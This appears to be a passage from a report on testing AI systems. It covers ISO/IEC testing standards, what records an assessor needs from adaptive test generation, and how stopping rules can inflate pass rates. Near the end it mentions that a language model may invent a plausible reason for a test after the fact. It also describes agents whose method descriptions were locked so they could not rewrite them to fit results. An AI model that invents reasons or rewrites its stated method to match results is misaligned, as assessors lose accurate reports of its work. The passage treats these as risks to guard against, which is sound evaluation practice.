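International standards offer some help with choosing tests. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), also known as TS 42119-2, applies the general standards for software testing to AI. Testers following its risk-based approach first identify what could go wrong, then choose suitable techniques. A newly found failure is evidence about risk, so this approach could justify further tests around it. The final draft's contents list covers data quality, model testing, test design, coverage and documentation, but has no separate heading for generating tests from earlier results. Companion documents cover verification and validation analysis, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and systems that generate text.

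An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), identifies the oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI. The techniques it covers include metamorphic testing, back-to-back testing (which compares two systems), coverage measures for neural networks, and exploratory testing. Exploratory testing is the closest of these to adaptive generation, since a person uses what one test reveals to design the next. The report also covers model updates and maintenance testing, where old failures become useful as seeds for new tests.

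In regulated industries, the required testing depends on how much harm a failure could do. *Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation* (Enoiu and Feldt, 2026) cites ISO 26262-6 for road vehicles and EN 50128 for railways, which both link testing techniques to safety integrity levels. In aviation, adaptive stress testing contributed to the certification case for ACAS X.

### What to write down

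An adaptive search may never produce the same tests again, so an assessor needs a record of how it arrived at them.

| Record | What the assessor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Starting cases and random seeds | Whether the search began near the dangers that matter, and whether it can be repeated |
| Exact versions of the system, generator and oracle, with prompts and settings | Whether the results apply to the system awaiting approval |
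| Budget, including runs used for training or tuning | How hard the search tried, and whether a comparison with another method is fair |
| Stopping rule, with the date it was fixed | Whether the tester stopped at a convenient moment |
| Every discarded test, with the reason | Whether real failures were dismissed as invalid, flaky or false alarms |
| Every repair, and every use of the retest set | Whether the retest set was still independent |

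The stopping rule can make test results misleading. Suppose a system fails one random test in 200, and a developer wants to report 500 passes in a row. The system has an 8% chance of passing a single series of 500 tests. If the developer makes a repair that has no effect after each failed series and then retests, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the first ten series will pass. An assessor who sees only the passing series would think the system much safer than it is.

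Records should also explain why each test exists. Enoiu and Feldt propose a short template for the test's goal, the claim it should support, the reason for writing it and the evidence a reviewer can inspect. In one of their examples, a tester checks a reactor's shutdown logic with two fault signals active at once. The specification doesn't cover this combination, so the test would look arbitrary if the record didn't explain that a related project had trouble with it.

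In an adaptive search, the reason for a new test is usually an earlier result, so the software can record which run led to each test. This is safer than asking a language model for the reason afterwards, because the model may invent a plausible one. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution with repairs. Each agent had to describe its method before training began, and the software locked the description so that the agent couldn't rewrite it to fit the result. Enoiu and Feldt have not yet tested whether their template helps reviewers catch bad tests.
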